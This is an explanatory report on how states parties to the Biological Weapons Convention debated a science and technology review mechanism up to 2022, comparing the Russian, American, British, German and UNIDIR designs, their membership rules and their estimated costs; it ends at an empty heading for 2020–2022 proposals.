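# Proposals for a science and technology review mechanism under the Biological Weapons Convention, up to 2022

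## How did the Convention keep up with science, and why did states want more?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapon and has been in force since March 1975. NTI, an American non-profit that tracks arms control agreements, counted 190 states parties (countries bound by the treaty) in April 2026. Biology has changed a great deal since 1972, yet the Convention has no standing body to advise its members on what the changes mean for the treaty. Since 1980, governments have proposed creating one, usually called a science and technology review mechanism. Many of the detailed plans date from the run-up to conferences in 2016 and 2022, but neither conference created the body. The 2022 conference set up a Working Group whose seven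 topics include science, and the group was still meeting in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I of the Convention prohibits any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile use. The same culture of anthrax bacteria can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. Pearson (2002), in *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference*, calls this the general purpose criterion. Its great merit is that it covers organisms nobody has made yet, because Article I does not rely on a list of forbidden agents.

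In 1969 the US Department of Defense told a congressional committee that scientists could probably make a new infective microorganism within five to ten years. *‘Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…’* (2021), an essay on the disarmament blog The Trench, takes its title from that forecast.

Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argue that the treaty needs scientific advice because science can change how well the treaty works, even if its ban already covers everything. New techniques may undermine export controls or make biological weapons look more useful to someone who had dismissed them. They may also help health services detect an outbreak or create more opportunities for peaceful cooperation. There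 are also many more countries to monitor. By UNIDIR's count, 31 countries published academic articles on biotechnology in 1990, and 113 did in 2018.

In early 2001, Australian researchers had just reported that a mousepox virus they had modified to carry a mouse immune-system gene overcame the genetic resistance of mice to the disease. *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, 2001) reports that scientists and officials discussed the result at length at a workshop in Prague that spring. The general purpose criterion already settled whether a weapon built on such work would be illegal. The participants discussed whether anyone should monitor this kind of research and how to teach scientists about its dangers, neither of which Article I addresses.

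### Who can decide anything

The Convention's drafters created no organisation to run it. Article XII provided for a single conference, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty was working. States parties have continued to hold review conferences roughly every five years and, without an alternative, these became the Convention's highest decision-making body. They work by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision.

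Since 2003, states parties have also met annually between review conferences, in what is known as the intersessional programme. These meetings can discuss a great deal but have almost no power to make decisions. According to The Trench, some delegations have suggested giving the annual meetings of states parties certain decision-making powers, but Iran has consistently opposed this, which is enough to block the change because decisions require consensus. If a proposal fails at one review conference, states therefore have to wait about five years for another chance to adopt it.

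The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), the very small secretariat in Geneva that states parties created in 2006, needs its mandate, staffing level and budget renewed at every review conference. Any scientific body would presumably face the same risk of not being renewed.

States parties divide chairmanships and committee seats among three regional groups: the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States (NAM), the Western Group and the Eastern European Group. For example, on the 20-member General Committee that steers a review conference, the NAM usually has ten places, the Western Group six and the Eastern European Group four. Many NAM members care most about Article X, the provision on peaceful cooperation and exchange in biology, and want richer countries to implement it more fully. They are less likely to support a plan for science review that offers them nothing on Article X.

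Many of the later proposals borrow from the chemical weapons treaty. Its members have an organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, whose conference meets every year and can vote by majority. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts advises the OPCW's director-general. The BWC has neither a director-general to receive such advice nor a verification body to use it, so anyone who wants to copy the chemical model must first work out who the advice is for.

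### The protocol that would have changed this

In the 1990s states parties tried to give the Convention the verification system and international organisation it lacked. A negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a legally binding addition to the Convention, known as the draft protocol, that would provide both. The United States rejected the chair's text on 25 July 2001. The group's session ended on 17 August without agreement on even a procedural report (Sims, 2001, *The Case for a BWC Committee of Oversight*).

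Under the draft's clause on science, the new organisation's conference "may direct the Director-General to establish a Scientific Advisory Board" of independent experts, whom the director-general would appoint for their expertise and from as wide a spread of regions as possible. The Trench argues that if the board was still optional at that late stage, the negotiators had never come close to agreeing on it, and the draft is worthless as a precedent. That is perhaps too harsh, since negotiators also leave things optional when they have bigger disputes to settle, but the draft did only allow a board to be set up later and did not create one.

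### Papers every five years

With no protocol, the only treaty basis for looking at science was one sentence of Article XII, which requires a review to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". For the first review conference, in 1980, the preparatory committee asked the depositary governments (the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) to write a background paper, and invited other states to comment or send their own views. For later conferences, it simply invited every state party to send information.

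Few did. Pearson went through the contributions for 1996 and 2001:

| State party | Pages in 1996 | Pages in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11 | 28 |
| United States | 8 | 10 |
| Sweden | 6 | 5 |
| Cuba | 3 | none |
| Switzerland | 2 | none |
| Germany | 1 | none |
| Finland | one line | none |
| South Africa | none | 6 |
| Bulgaria | none | 1 |

Finland wrote one line, saying that it had made no relevant scientific developments. Cuba's contribution, which opens the compilation from the United Nations (1996), lists what Cuban institutes had achieved over 25 years. Some papers judged what a development meant for the treaty, while others only described it. In 2001, two of the Convention's 143 states parties wrote roughly three quarters of the pages.

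The papers were due four weeks before a conference opened, but some arrived after it had begun. The American contribution for 1986, the United Nations' *Background document on new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (1986), is dated 8 September, the day that year's conference began.

Each review conference's assessment of science produced a paragraph or two in its final declaration. In 1980 the states parties said they believed Article I had proved comprehensive enough to cover recent developments. In 1986 they named microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology as fields that caused apprehension, and in 1996 they added molecular biology and genome studies. Participants in the Prague workshop warned that dropping a field from the list later might suggest that it no longer mattered, so the list could only grow. By 2011 the wording in a United Nations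 document before the Seventh Review Conference applied Article I to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields.

Pearson rightly values these paragraphs because they rule out the argument that some new technique falls outside the ban, but they settle only that question. Successive conferences confirmed that Article I covered the new science, but nobody was responsible for working out what else states parties should do about it.

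### Thirty years of asking

Revill and colleagues trace the proposals back to the first review conference in 1980, when Argentina suggested a system for the "periodic evaluation" of science and technology. In 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany wanted a group of scientific experts to study the latest biological developments relevant to compliance. The NAM opposed other proposals that year for a standing or interim committee to help run the Convention. Sims recalls that the idea of a committee to work between conferences came up again in 1991 but failed over who would chair it and who would pay.

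Sims, a British scholar of the treaty, proposed a Committee of Oversight, with scientific and legal panels under it, to serve between review conferences and remedy what he called the treaty's "institutional deficit". Participants in Prague had wondered whether biology now moved too fast for a conference every five years. Pearson thought that, if it did, Sims's plan could be a good solution.

At the review conference that opened in November 2001, the European Union and Japan each proposed a Scientific Advisory Panel, according to tables in Pearson's *Return to Geneva* (2002). The conference never properly considered the idea. Late on the last afternoon, the United States demanded an end to the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for eleven months. When it resumed, states parties created no panel and settled for annual one-week meetings to "discuss, and promote common understanding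 and effective action" (United Nations, 2002).

In 2006, twelve Latin American states proposed a "flexible ad hoc follow-up mechanism" through which governmental experts would meet to analyse developments in biotechnology, genetic engineering and related fields. The proposals of 1986 and 2001 had instead called for a group or panel of scientists. States parties have disagreed ever since about which of these two forms to adopt.

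### The standing agenda item, 2012–2015

The Seventh Review Conference, in December 2011, made science a standing agenda item for the first time, alongside cooperation under Article X and national implementation. A fourth topic changed every two years. States parties continued to meet for ten days a year, in a five-day Meeting of Experts followed by a five-day Meeting of States Parties. All conclusions required consensus. The United Nations' *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015) sets out the decision and shows how the arrangement worked in its last year.

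In August 2015, 100 states parties attended the Meeting of Experts in Geneva. They spent two sessions on science, the same as on each of the other three topics. Afterwards the chair, Malaysia's ambassador, collected the proposals and conclusions into a long annex, which the meeting noted "had not been agreed and had no status". The annex went to a December meeting that could not take substantive decisions, and the review conference followed in 2016. A scientist who raised something important at the August meeting had little reason to expect anyone to act on it soon.

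The most quoted complaint is that there was too little time to review new developments. In its April 2016 working paper, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Russia put that time at about 4.5 hours a year, or 18 hours over the four years. Russia was proposing a scientific committee of its own design, so it had an interest in a low figure, but the figure is consistent with two sessions a year.

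A fuller list came from a roundtable that science academies held in Geneva on 26 April 2016, with participants from 13 countries. The meeting summary, IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (IAP is the global network of science academies), gives these shortcomings:

- The review conference fixed the topics for five years at a time, yet gave little guidance on how to treat each one from year to year.
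- Fast-moving advances did not get timely attention.
- Non-specialists contributed too much, and policy mixed with the technical discussion.
- Invited experts described their science and had trouble focusing on what it meant for the Convention.
- There was little real exchange in the discussions, and specific questions from states parties went without answers.
- Contributions from side events and informal sessions rarely found their way into the formal work, and a shortage of resources limited their use in any case.
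- It was hard to tell from the formal work what scientific advice the Convention needed.

Participants also said that the science was getting lost in the general business of the meetings, and that technical discussion did not translate into policy. Some thought the arrangement had been useful because it brought scientists and diplomats together in a meeting open to every state party. The summary records what people raised on the day, whether or not everyone agreed.

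The record of the 2015 meeting helps explain the complaint about policy. In a paper for that meeting, Iran insisted that new scientific developments must never become a pretext for trade restrictions. Pakistan made a similar point about technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses, while Italy defended export controls as compatible with Article X. The 2011 list of science topics encouraged some of this policy debate, because it included codes of conduct and education alongside developments open to misuse.

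More hours and a separate meeting would help with some of these faults, but not all. The participants wanted experts to say what an advance meant for the Convention, but also wanted policy kept out of the discussion. It is hard to do both, because a question such as whether a new technique calls for tighter controls is partly technical and partly political. The participants had working papers from several governments, but could not agree on whether a small committee or an open meeting would do the job better.

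## What did governments propose up to the 2016 review conference?

In October 2011, India submitted its *Proposal for structured and systematic review of science and technology developments*. The proposal drew on a 2010 message in which the UN Secretary-General told states parties that biology was advancing fast enough to need regular, structured monitoring. The standing agenda item that states parties created that December closely resembled India's plan.

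India wanted states parties to look each year for advances that someone could use to break the Convention, particularly for bioterrorism, and for advances that could help detect, diagnose and treat pandemic diseases. It asked them to pick out those most useful to developing countries. They would also look for new risks in dual-use research (which has both peaceful and harmful uses), examine voluntary codes of conduct for scientists and companies, and keep up with relevant science at organisations such as the World Health Organization.

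India proposed making science an annual item at the Meeting of Experts and the Meeting of States Parties, without asking for a new body. The Meeting of Experts would try to attract as many scientists and companies as possible. The meetings would produce reports with recommendations, and the next review conference would decide what to do about them. Australia, Japan and New Zealand's *Proposal for the annual review of advances in science and technology* (2011), a three-page paper, followed eight days later.

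States parties adopted the annual agenda item, so they partly tried India's idea from 2012 to 2015. The main weakness was the reports. For example, the 2015 annex was not agreed.

In December 2013, halfway through that period, Switzerland asked for more in the two-page *Establishing a dedicated structure for the review of developments in biological science* (2013). In 2015 it wrote two further papers on what such a process would have to take into account and how other organisations ran theirs. Delegations at the December 2015 meeting widely accepted that the Convention had to take account of new science but did not agree on how, according to BWPP's *Third day* (2015). BWPP, the BioWeapons Prevention Project, is a civil society network, and Richard Guthrie writes its daily reports from the Convention's meetings.

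Governments submitted most of the detailed plans in 2016, to the Preparatory Committee for the Eighth Review Conference. The committee met for two days in April and five in August. Such committees normally settle only procedure, but this one also discussed substance. Governments sent it about 39 working papers, compared with none for the 2006 and 2011 committees.

### Russia's committee of twenty

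Russia proposed the most complete plan. It drafted a decision for the review conference to adopt, and terms of reference and rules of procedure for a Scientific Advisory Committee. The committee would run as a trial from 2017 to 2021, and the Ninth Review Conference would then evaluate its performance and review its terms.

The body Russia proposed would have [20] members, with the square brackets showing that the number was still open. The three regional groups would each appoint members by consensus for five years. Members could come from universities, research institutes, biotechnology companies, or defence and military organisations, but would serve in an individual capacity as independent experts. Russia also suggested that someone from Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland could advise the conference president on how to cover a good range of scientific fields.

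The draft did not say how many seats each group would get. In a footnote, Russia cited the General Committee's 20 seats and their 10/6/4 split, but only as a precedent. It also cited, for comparison, the OPCW's board, which grew from 20 members to 25 after a 2004 decision, to cover more regions and fields. Russia left the final number to depend on efficiency, geography and resources.

The appointment rule had a serious weakness because it let one country stop the committee from starting work. Each group would decide by consensus, so one country could block every candidate from its own group, and the committee could not begin until all three groups had made their appointments. Russia offered the committee as a way to strengthen the Convention without waiting for a new treaty, but the plan gave any opposing country a second chance to veto it after the review conference.

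Russia took most of the committee's tasks from the list of science topics that states parties had agreed in 2011. Members would assess advances that could be misused and advances that could help with disease, as well as national biological risk management, codes of conduct, education, and developments relevant to other international organisations. States parties could collectively add items to the agenda. They could also set up temporary working groups on specific issues, each chaired by a committee member. Observers would need written permission to attend.

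The committee would report to states parties every year and produce a combined report for the 2021 review conference. Members would adopt reports by consensus, but if they could not agree on conclusions or recommendations, the report would set out the minority views. That is a sensible rule for scientific advice, since governments may need to know where experts disagree.

The common budget would pay for one session a year. Any further sessions, and all meetings of the temporary working groups, would be held "at no additional cost to States Parties", and a trust fund would collect voluntary contributions.

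In *Russian side event* (2016), a talk to delegates in Geneva on 26 April, Vladimir Ladanov of the Russian foreign ministry explained the reasoning behind the plan. He argued that there are regional perspectives on science and that appointment by the regional groups would guarantee that these were heard. He also argued that paying from the common budget would let experts from many regions take part, making the advice more credible. The committee would report directly to a meeting of states parties, which would decide on any follow-up, a process Ladanov called "owned, driven and fully controlled by States Parties".

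Russia issued a revised version on 4 July. The tasks that Revill and colleagues quote from it match those in the April text. *Nations Debate How to Review BWC* (Mackby, 2016), written after the August meeting, still described a committee of 20 members from the three regional groups, so the basic design had not changed.

### A seat for every state

In papers dated 11 April 2016, the United States and the United Kingdom both proposed a review that any state party could join. Under the American proposal, each state could send one or two technical experts, who Mackby reports would bring expertise suited to each year's work plan. A government could therefore send a virologist one year and a specialist in DNA synthesis the next, whereas members under Russia's proposal would serve for five years whatever the topic.

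The United Kingdom proposed a group of government experts that would take its tasks from the annual meeting of states parties and assess new developments "and how they may impact on the operation of the Convention" (quoted in Revill and colleagues). This addressed the complaint that invited experts had neglected the effect of such developments on the Convention. Finland, Norway and Sweden followed on 25 April with a paper on the importance of an "active review process", which would also follow the open model.

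These plans continued the old disagreement over whether to have a panel of scientists or a meeting of governmental experts. A government expert at an open meeting speaks for the country that sent them. Governments would also have chosen the members of the body Russia proposed, but those members would not have had to speak for them.

The European Union was less specific. IDSA (2016), an Indian defence research institute, reports that it supported "more frequent and focused assessments" of science, possibly with a standing advisory function inside the ISU. Such a function might have been the cheapest option. IAP records that participants at the academies' roundtable in April heard that a dedicated member of staff would cost about as much as four days of meetings with interpretation, but that it is hard to recruit someone with the right skills through the UN system. There was broad agreement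 that the advice should go to states parties and not to the secretariat.

### Spain, Switzerland and the question of independence

On 10 August, during the second session, Spain submitted a paper on the elements of a "politically independent process". In April, by contrast, many delegations had called for governments to lead any review, with experts supplying technical input, according to BWPP's *The opening day of the Preparatory Committee* (2016). Ladanov had presented full control by states parties as an advantage of Russia's plan.

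Governments can keep some control without compromising the experts' independence if they choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, but don't interfere in what the experts write. Russia's draft went some way towards this by having members serve in an individual capacity. But a regional group that can choose an expert by consensus can also make sure that the expert is unlikely to challenge its governments, and members from defence ministries might find it hard to act independently of their employers.

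Switzerland tried to bring the plans together. In April 2016 it submitted a paper on strengthening the review process, and on 19 July it submitted another on who should sit on a review body. The July paper listed where the proposals agreed and where they differed. Switzerland continued this approach after the review conference with *Need to establish a BWC Science and Technology Review Process* (2017), which lists fourteen papers submitted since 2011 and finds "a significant degree of convergence on a number of key issues". The proposals converged on the need for a regular review, but much less on who should take part in it.

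### Iran's case

Iran's starting point was peaceful exchange under Article X. In August 2015, it warned against new trade restrictions and asked the coming review conference to act on science in a way that would help countries produce medicines, vaccines and diagnostics. In a statement for the Non-Aligned Movement the same month, Iran called for a plan for exchanging new technology between developed and developing countries. The Trench's *Staring at disarmament's Rubik Cube*, which quotes both texts, notes that neither explicitly mentioned a review mechanism.

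In December 2015, Iran complained that some countries used the term "dual use" unilaterally and for political ends, to justify restricting or denying technology to others. It argued that monitoring scientific advances was a job for "an authorized body, which has not been created under this Convention". It said states could consider creating one through a jointly negotiated, legally binding instrument that gave the body a specific mandate. The Trench takes this to mean that a review mechanism had no place under the Convention without such an instrument.

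By October 2016 Iran had submitted a paper on the review process itself. Revill and colleagues quote its emphasis on "enhanced cooperation and sharing of the related know-how and technologies". So Iran did see a use for a science review, provided it led to more sharing.

Its worry had some basis, because if an official committee described a technique as dangerous, exporting countries would have a new reason to refuse licences for the equipment. China and Pakistan had related concerns, and proposed a system under the Convention to agree export controls and review refusals. Mackby reports that the United Kingdom told the August meeting that countries had issued thousands of licences between 2011 and 2016 and denied very few. This suggests that outright denials were rare, though it doesn't account for companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

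Iran's condition that a binding instrument come first was a much bigger obstacle than its worry. The United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and Russia said in August 2016 that it would like a binding agreement but would not pursue one, because it understood that Washington would not accept it. Insisting on this condition in practice postponed the review indefinitely. Changing the membership would not have met the condition, since Russia's committee and the American open meeting would both have rested on a review conference decision, not a new treaty.

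The Trench adds that Iran dislikes discussing subjects that the Convention does not mention, such as biorisk management, which was one of the tasks on Russia's list.

### Small board or open meeting?

The small board's main advantage is continuity. Members who work together for five years get to know both the science and the treaty, and they can follow a subject from one year to the next. According to IAP, a working group at the academies' roundtable thought this would give members a more nuanced understanding of policy. The group thought an open meeting would bring in more kinds of expertise but would be harder to focus on a specific task.

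The difference in size is considerable. Mackby counted 111 countries at the August session, so the American plan would have brought together between 111 and 222 experts if each country had sent one or two. Another group at the roundtable concluded that agreeing a consensus report in an open meeting would take too much time away from discussing science. The chair could write the report alone more quickly, but it might then carry less weight.

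A similar problem arose at the end of the August session, when the chair, Ambassador György Molnár of Hungary, presented a summary under his own responsibility. Iran asked for a suspension of a little under an hour and returned with a NAM statement that the text was unbalanced and should not bind anyone. The meeting then added a sentence to its formal report recording that delegations had expressed views on the summary, according to CBW Events' *The resumed BWC Preparatory Committee* (2016). The summary covered much more than science, but since it drew these objections without being binding, a chair's report that recommended controls on a new technique would probably have drawn them too.

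A board of twenty people cannot cover everything from gene editing to codes of conduct, and Russia's proposal relied on temporary working groups to fill the gaps. But Russia wanted those groups to cost states parties nothing extra, so the board's access to wider expertise would have depended on voluntary contributions or on experts who could pay their own way.

The board looks cheaper overall than an open meeting. BWPP reports that delegates expected a selected committee to cost less and work more flexibly, and noted that some countries could not afford to send experts to an open meeting. Under Russia's plan, every state party would contribute to the board's annual session through the common budget, whereas most governments would pay for their own experts at an open meeting and a few donors would probably have to sponsor the rest. In August 2016, for example, 35 experts from 24 countries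 attended with help from Australia, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland and the European Union.

The common budget was not a reliable source of money either. In April, delegates learned that states parties owed about $400,000 in agreed contributions from several years, and in August Molnár reminded them that the Convention could not spend money it had not received.

The small board seems better suited to producing usable advice, because the open plans would have kept much of the arrangement that had worked badly from 2012 to 2015. But an open meeting avoids the need to select members, a process that can become political before the scientists begin work. From 2019, some governments tried to get round this problem by combining the two models.

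Both models also needed another body to set the committee's questions. The United Kingdom gave that role to the annual meeting, while Russia left it to a body that the review conference would name. In August delegations disagreed about whether annual meetings could make any decisions, even to change the topics on their own agenda. If they could not, either committee might have spent five years on questions that governments had chosen in 2016.

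### How delegations received the plans

According to Roul (2016) in *PrepCom*, the two major points of discussion in April were science and how to make the annual meetings more effective. On the first day, delegations broadly agreed that the Convention needed a better and lasting way to review science, but they had no clear common ground on how to set one up. Some thought that they could separate technical questions from political ones, while others replied that every technical issue in this field has a political context.

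Delegations at the same session dropped the secretariat's background paper on science for the review conference. They kept one on universal membership because dropping it might have made the subject look less important, but nobody made that argument for science. BWPP's *The Preparatory Committee concludes its first session* (2016) explains that few delegates had found the science paper useful because it consisted mostly of national contributions. It also suggests that the new plans met so little criticism because nobody wanted to use political capital attacking someone else's proposal at that stage.

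The August session was livelier, with delegations answering each other instead of reading out prepared statements. The discussion of science focused on how to balance inclusiveness against a smaller, cheaper process. Many delegations praised Switzerland's comparison of the plans. The United States pointed out that states parties could hold review conferences more often if five years was too long to wait for decisions. CBW Events records that no delegation spoke against reviewing science, though Iran could welcome a review in principle and still object to every proposed body.

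Russia then suggested that the governments that had submitted papers on science meet and try to write a joint proposal, much as a group at the academies' roundtable had recommended in April. India gently objected that countries without a paper might still be interested in the subject, and Molnár agreed that any consultations should include them. India had no new paper of its own on science review that year. It was working with France to promote a database for emergency assistance, and in April it had called for the Convention to have its own way to investigate alleged attacks.

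Guthrie thought the prospects for developing the science proposals were high, but warned that the need for consensus could hinder them. He expected governments at the November conference to negotiate a science review as part of a package that also covered the future of the annual meetings and the secretariat.

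## What designs followed, and how do they compare?

The review conference of November 2016 created no review mechanism, but governments and researchers kept designing one. The 2016 proposals had focused on who would sit on the body, more than on who would set its questions, who would use its advice and who would pay which costs. Scientists and diplomats had discussed those last three issues at the academies' roundtable that April.

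### Questions, readers and money

According to IAP, few participants at the roundtable wanted the review conference to fix a full programme of topics in advance. Participants also did not think anyone could review all the relevant science every year. Some favoured an annual theme, while others wanted the scientists to answer specific questions from states parties or from the chair of the annual meetings.

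The wording of those questions matters because a scientific body can answer only some of them. It can estimate, for example, how much skill and equipment someone would need to make a virus from a published genetic sequence, but it can't decide whether governments should therefore tighten export controls. The roundtable suggested a go-between who would turn governments' concerns into questions that scientists could answer, and report the answers back. The go-between could be the chair or a vice-chair of the annual meetings, or a coordinator who served for several years.

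Participants expected technical experts in national governments to want detail and diplomats to need plain language. They thought the body should write a report and brief states parties every time it met. Some warned that governments can use long technical discussions to put off political decisions.

The designs generally called for states parties to pay, since the advice was for them. One option, as in Russia's plan, was to fund the core work from the common budget and the rest from voluntary contributions. Under any arrangement, experts from poorer countries would need help with their costs.

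The roundtable also considered having a single scientific adviser instead of a committee, like the chief scientists who advise some governments, but many participants preferred a process that drew on experts from several countries. Academics discussed ad hoc working groups, peer review, wikis (web pages that many people can edit) and standing boards. By 2019 the discussion included an argument for a hybrid, because the review should be broad in scope, involve many kinds of contributor and be open about its methods and data. A wiki would be cheap and quick to update, but governments would probably not accept it as advice to the Convention if nobody was responsible for its contents.

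### A forum of 21 experts

In December 2017, states parties agreed on a new intersessional programme that gave science its own annual meeting of experts, MX2. Each meeting lasted two days and was open to every state party. This dealt with the complaint that science was getting lost in other business, but states parties still had no standing group to do the analysis.

On 1 July 2019, Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, proposed a Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum. As Revill and colleagues describe it, the forum would have 21 members serving five-year terms. Each of the three regional groups would nominate seven, and states parties would appoint them at each review conference. The members would elect their own chair and meet for five days a year, before the meetings of experts. Their reports would record disagreements as well as agreements.

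The forum could also call on a roster of up to 20 further experts from each regional group, or 60 in all. A roster is quicker to use than Russia's temporary working groups because the experts are already listed, but the ISU, with a staff of three, would have to manage it and keep it up to date. Sweden had backed an open process in 2016, so its support for the forum suggests that governments were not firmly attached to one model.

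The appointment rule was risky. If a review conference ended in deadlock, as the one in 2016 largely had, nobody could appoint the next 21 members. All the members' terms would also end at the same time. Members of the OPCW's board serve three years and can stay for another three, yet its director-general once extended five members' terms to avoid a severe gap in expertise. One person Revill and colleagues interviewed suggested staggered six-year terms for the BWC.

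Equal shares would also have been a hard sell to the largest group. Littlewood (2021), in *Potential outcomes of the Ninth BWC Review Conference*, counts 120 NAM members among the states parties, or about two thirds of the 183 that UNIDIR surveyed. The share of seats for the NAM depends heavily on the rule:

- With seven seats per group, it gets a third of the forum.
- With the General Committee's split of ten, six and four, it gets half.
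- With seats in proportion to membership, it would get about 14 of the 21.

The Eastern European Group gains most from equal shares, rising from a fifth of the seats under the General Committee's split to a third. The 2017 programme set a precedent for treating the groups equally by giving each the chair at six of the 18 meetings planned for 2018 to 2020. But a chair is supposed to serve the whole meeting, whereas a forum member helps decide the content of the advice. Governments would probably still care how many seats each group gets, though in principle the split shouldn't matter if members are independent experts.

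At the 2022 review conference, Russia left the Eastern European Group and announced a "Group of One", according to *BWC Meetings*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. If applied literally, a rule of seven seats per group would now give Russia as many seats as the entire Non-Aligned Movement.

Germany presented the forum at MX2 in summer 2019, and Russia promoted its own committee there at a breakfast event (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2019). Reaching Critical Will's *Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention* lists Germany, Switzerland, China, Japan and the United States among those willing to consider a scientific advisory board. The United Kingdom preferred the term "review mechanism". Cuba doubted that a board was practical, and Iran opposed a committee because the BWC lacks the structure of the chemical weapons treaty.

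In a summary attached to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019), the chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, saw broad support for considering a structured review. He thought views were converging on the need for geographical diversity, wide expertise, protection from political influence, and enough staff and money. Supporters of a small board and of an open meeting could both accept these features, so the list did little to settle the choice between the two designs.

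### What 42 governments told UNIDIR

Revill and colleagues tried to find out what states parties wanted in a 2021 UNIDIR study, a joint project with the German government and the ISU. They examined 20 scientific advisory bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies and reviewed past BWC proposals. They also emailed an anonymous questionnaire to all 183 states parties and followed up by email and telephone.

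Forty-two governments replied, or fewer than one in four: 18 from the NAM, 17 from the Western Group and seven from the Eastern European Group. The NAM supplied 43% of the replies, although it makes up about two thirds of the states parties. The researchers warn that the results are not statistically representative. Governments that replied were probably more interested in the subject than those that did not, which would exaggerate support. A few governments first sent conflicting sets of answers from different departments, and the researchers had to ask them to agree on one.

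With those limits, 39 of the 42 respondents called a mechanism important or essential. The doubters argued that a mechanism wasn't justified without a verification system, or before the Convention had a body to implement Article X. The Trench suspects that Iran was the one state that answered "not important".

The respondents differed more on what the mechanism should do. All 41 who answered thought it important or essential to cover the risks of new science, and 37 said the same of the benefits. Fewer, 28 of 40, said this of cooperation under Article X, including 16 of 17 NAM respondents but only seven of 16 Western ones. A plan limited to identifying dangerous advances would leave out the cooperation that nearly every NAM respondent wanted.

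Of the respondents, 23 preferred limited membership and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Both the Western Group and the NAM were divided, so this was not simply a dispute between richer and poorer countries. One supporter of an open meeting argued that every state party has a right to take part in any discussion under the Convention, an objection that applies to any small board, however its members are chosen.

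Respondents wanted both governments and experts to help choose the topics. Of those who answered, 33 of 37 thought states parties should have an important or essential role, and 33 of 39 thought the same of the mechanism's own participants. Revill and colleagues doubt that states parties would let the experts choose freely. Their other options were:

- the annual meeting of states parties
- the review conference
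- an intermediary body
- the chairs of the annual meetings, working with the ISU

An intermediary or the chairs could react fastest to a new development. One respondent warned that topics must not be subject to a veto, but the two conferences work by consensus, so any state could block a topic there.

Respondents also wanted recommendations, which 37 of 38 rated as an important or essential product. Revill and colleagues point out that it is unclear what governments would do with recommendations, since scientists may know little about the treaty's politics and each country makes its own laws. Analysis may be safer to start with, and 36 of the 42 respondents included it in their preferred mandate.

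### Three models and their costs

Revill and colleagues then developed three models. Their limited model is a board of 20 to 30 experts nominated by states parties, who could serve up to two three-year terms. The board would meet in Geneva for a week to discuss the science and again for three days to draft. The review conference would set its topics, and the chairs of the annual meetings could add others between review conferences.

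In the open model, any state party could send one or two experts, normally at its own expense, to a single week-long meeting. The chair of the annual meeting of states parties would choose a leadership team from these experts, and participants would finish the report online.

The hybrid model starts with a one-week open meeting, perhaps alongside an existing scientific conference. Someone from the ISU writes a factual report of the discussion, which goes to states parties and a committee of 20 experts. The committee works out what the science means for the Convention, turns the report into readable briefings and makes recommendations where appropriate. Its leaders then present the results to the annual meeting of states parties.

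The researchers estimated these annual costs:

| Item | Limited | Open | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and subsistence | $166,150 | $82,400 | $155,408 |
| Meeting rooms | $6,160 | $3,850 | $6,160 |
| Translation | $44,200 | $44,200 | $49,725 |
| Full-time ISU post | $188,580 | $188,580 | $188,580 |
| Total | $405,090 | $319,030 | $399,873 |

The limited and open models both include $232,780 for the staff post and translation. Most of the difference in their costs comes from the second meeting of the limited model's board. If the board did its drafting online instead, the limited model would cost $329,630, only $10,600 more than the open model. That difference would remain because flying in 25 board members costs more than sponsoring 20 experts from poorer countries. Cost to the common budget is therefore a weak reason to prefer one model to the other.

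The hybrid estimate looks slightly too high because it includes travel to the drafting meeting for 25 people, although the committee has 20 members. Removing the extra five would lower the estimate by about $14,600.

None of the totals includes interpretation, which could affect the cost more than the choice of model. If four days of meetings with interpretation cost about as much as a staff member, as was said at the roundtable, UNIDIR's figure for the post implies roughly $47,000 a day, or $236,000 for a week. A committee of 20 might agree to work in one language, but that would be harder in an open meeting. The total for the open model also leaves out what governments would spend on their own experts. If each of the 96 delegations at MX2 in 2019 had sent one expert and sponsors had covered 20 of them, the other 76 would have cost their governments about $280,000 at UNIDIR's rate for a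 week in Geneva.

Littlewood puts the cost of the Convention's annual meetings, including the ISU's staff, at about $1.5 million a year. The three models would add between a fifth and a little over a quarter to that. Revill and colleagues calculate that many states parties would each pay less than $100 a year if the costs were divided in the usual way.

A more serious problem is that governments were reluctant to pay for participants to attend. In the survey, 33 of 40 respondents supported paying for meetings and 27 for staff support, but only 14 supported paying travel and subsistence for all participants. Hiring a room for a week costs $3,850, and bringing 25 experts to Geneva for the week costs $93,000. The limited model therefore depends on spending that most respondents did not support. Even help for participants from poorer countries, which the open and hybrid models need, had only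 17 supporters.

The hybrid's main advantage is political, because a government without a seat on the committee could still send an expert to the open meeting, so exclusion would matter less. This division of work has some precedent, since the OPCW's board drew heavily on reports from workshops it held with an international chemistry union. But the hybrid doesn't remove the problem of selection. In UNIDIR's version, the chair of the annual meeting picks the 20 committee members, which gives one diplomat a great deal of influence. The ISU's rapporteur would also have to decide which parts of a week-long discussion reached the committee.

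### What governments tabled from 2020 to 2022

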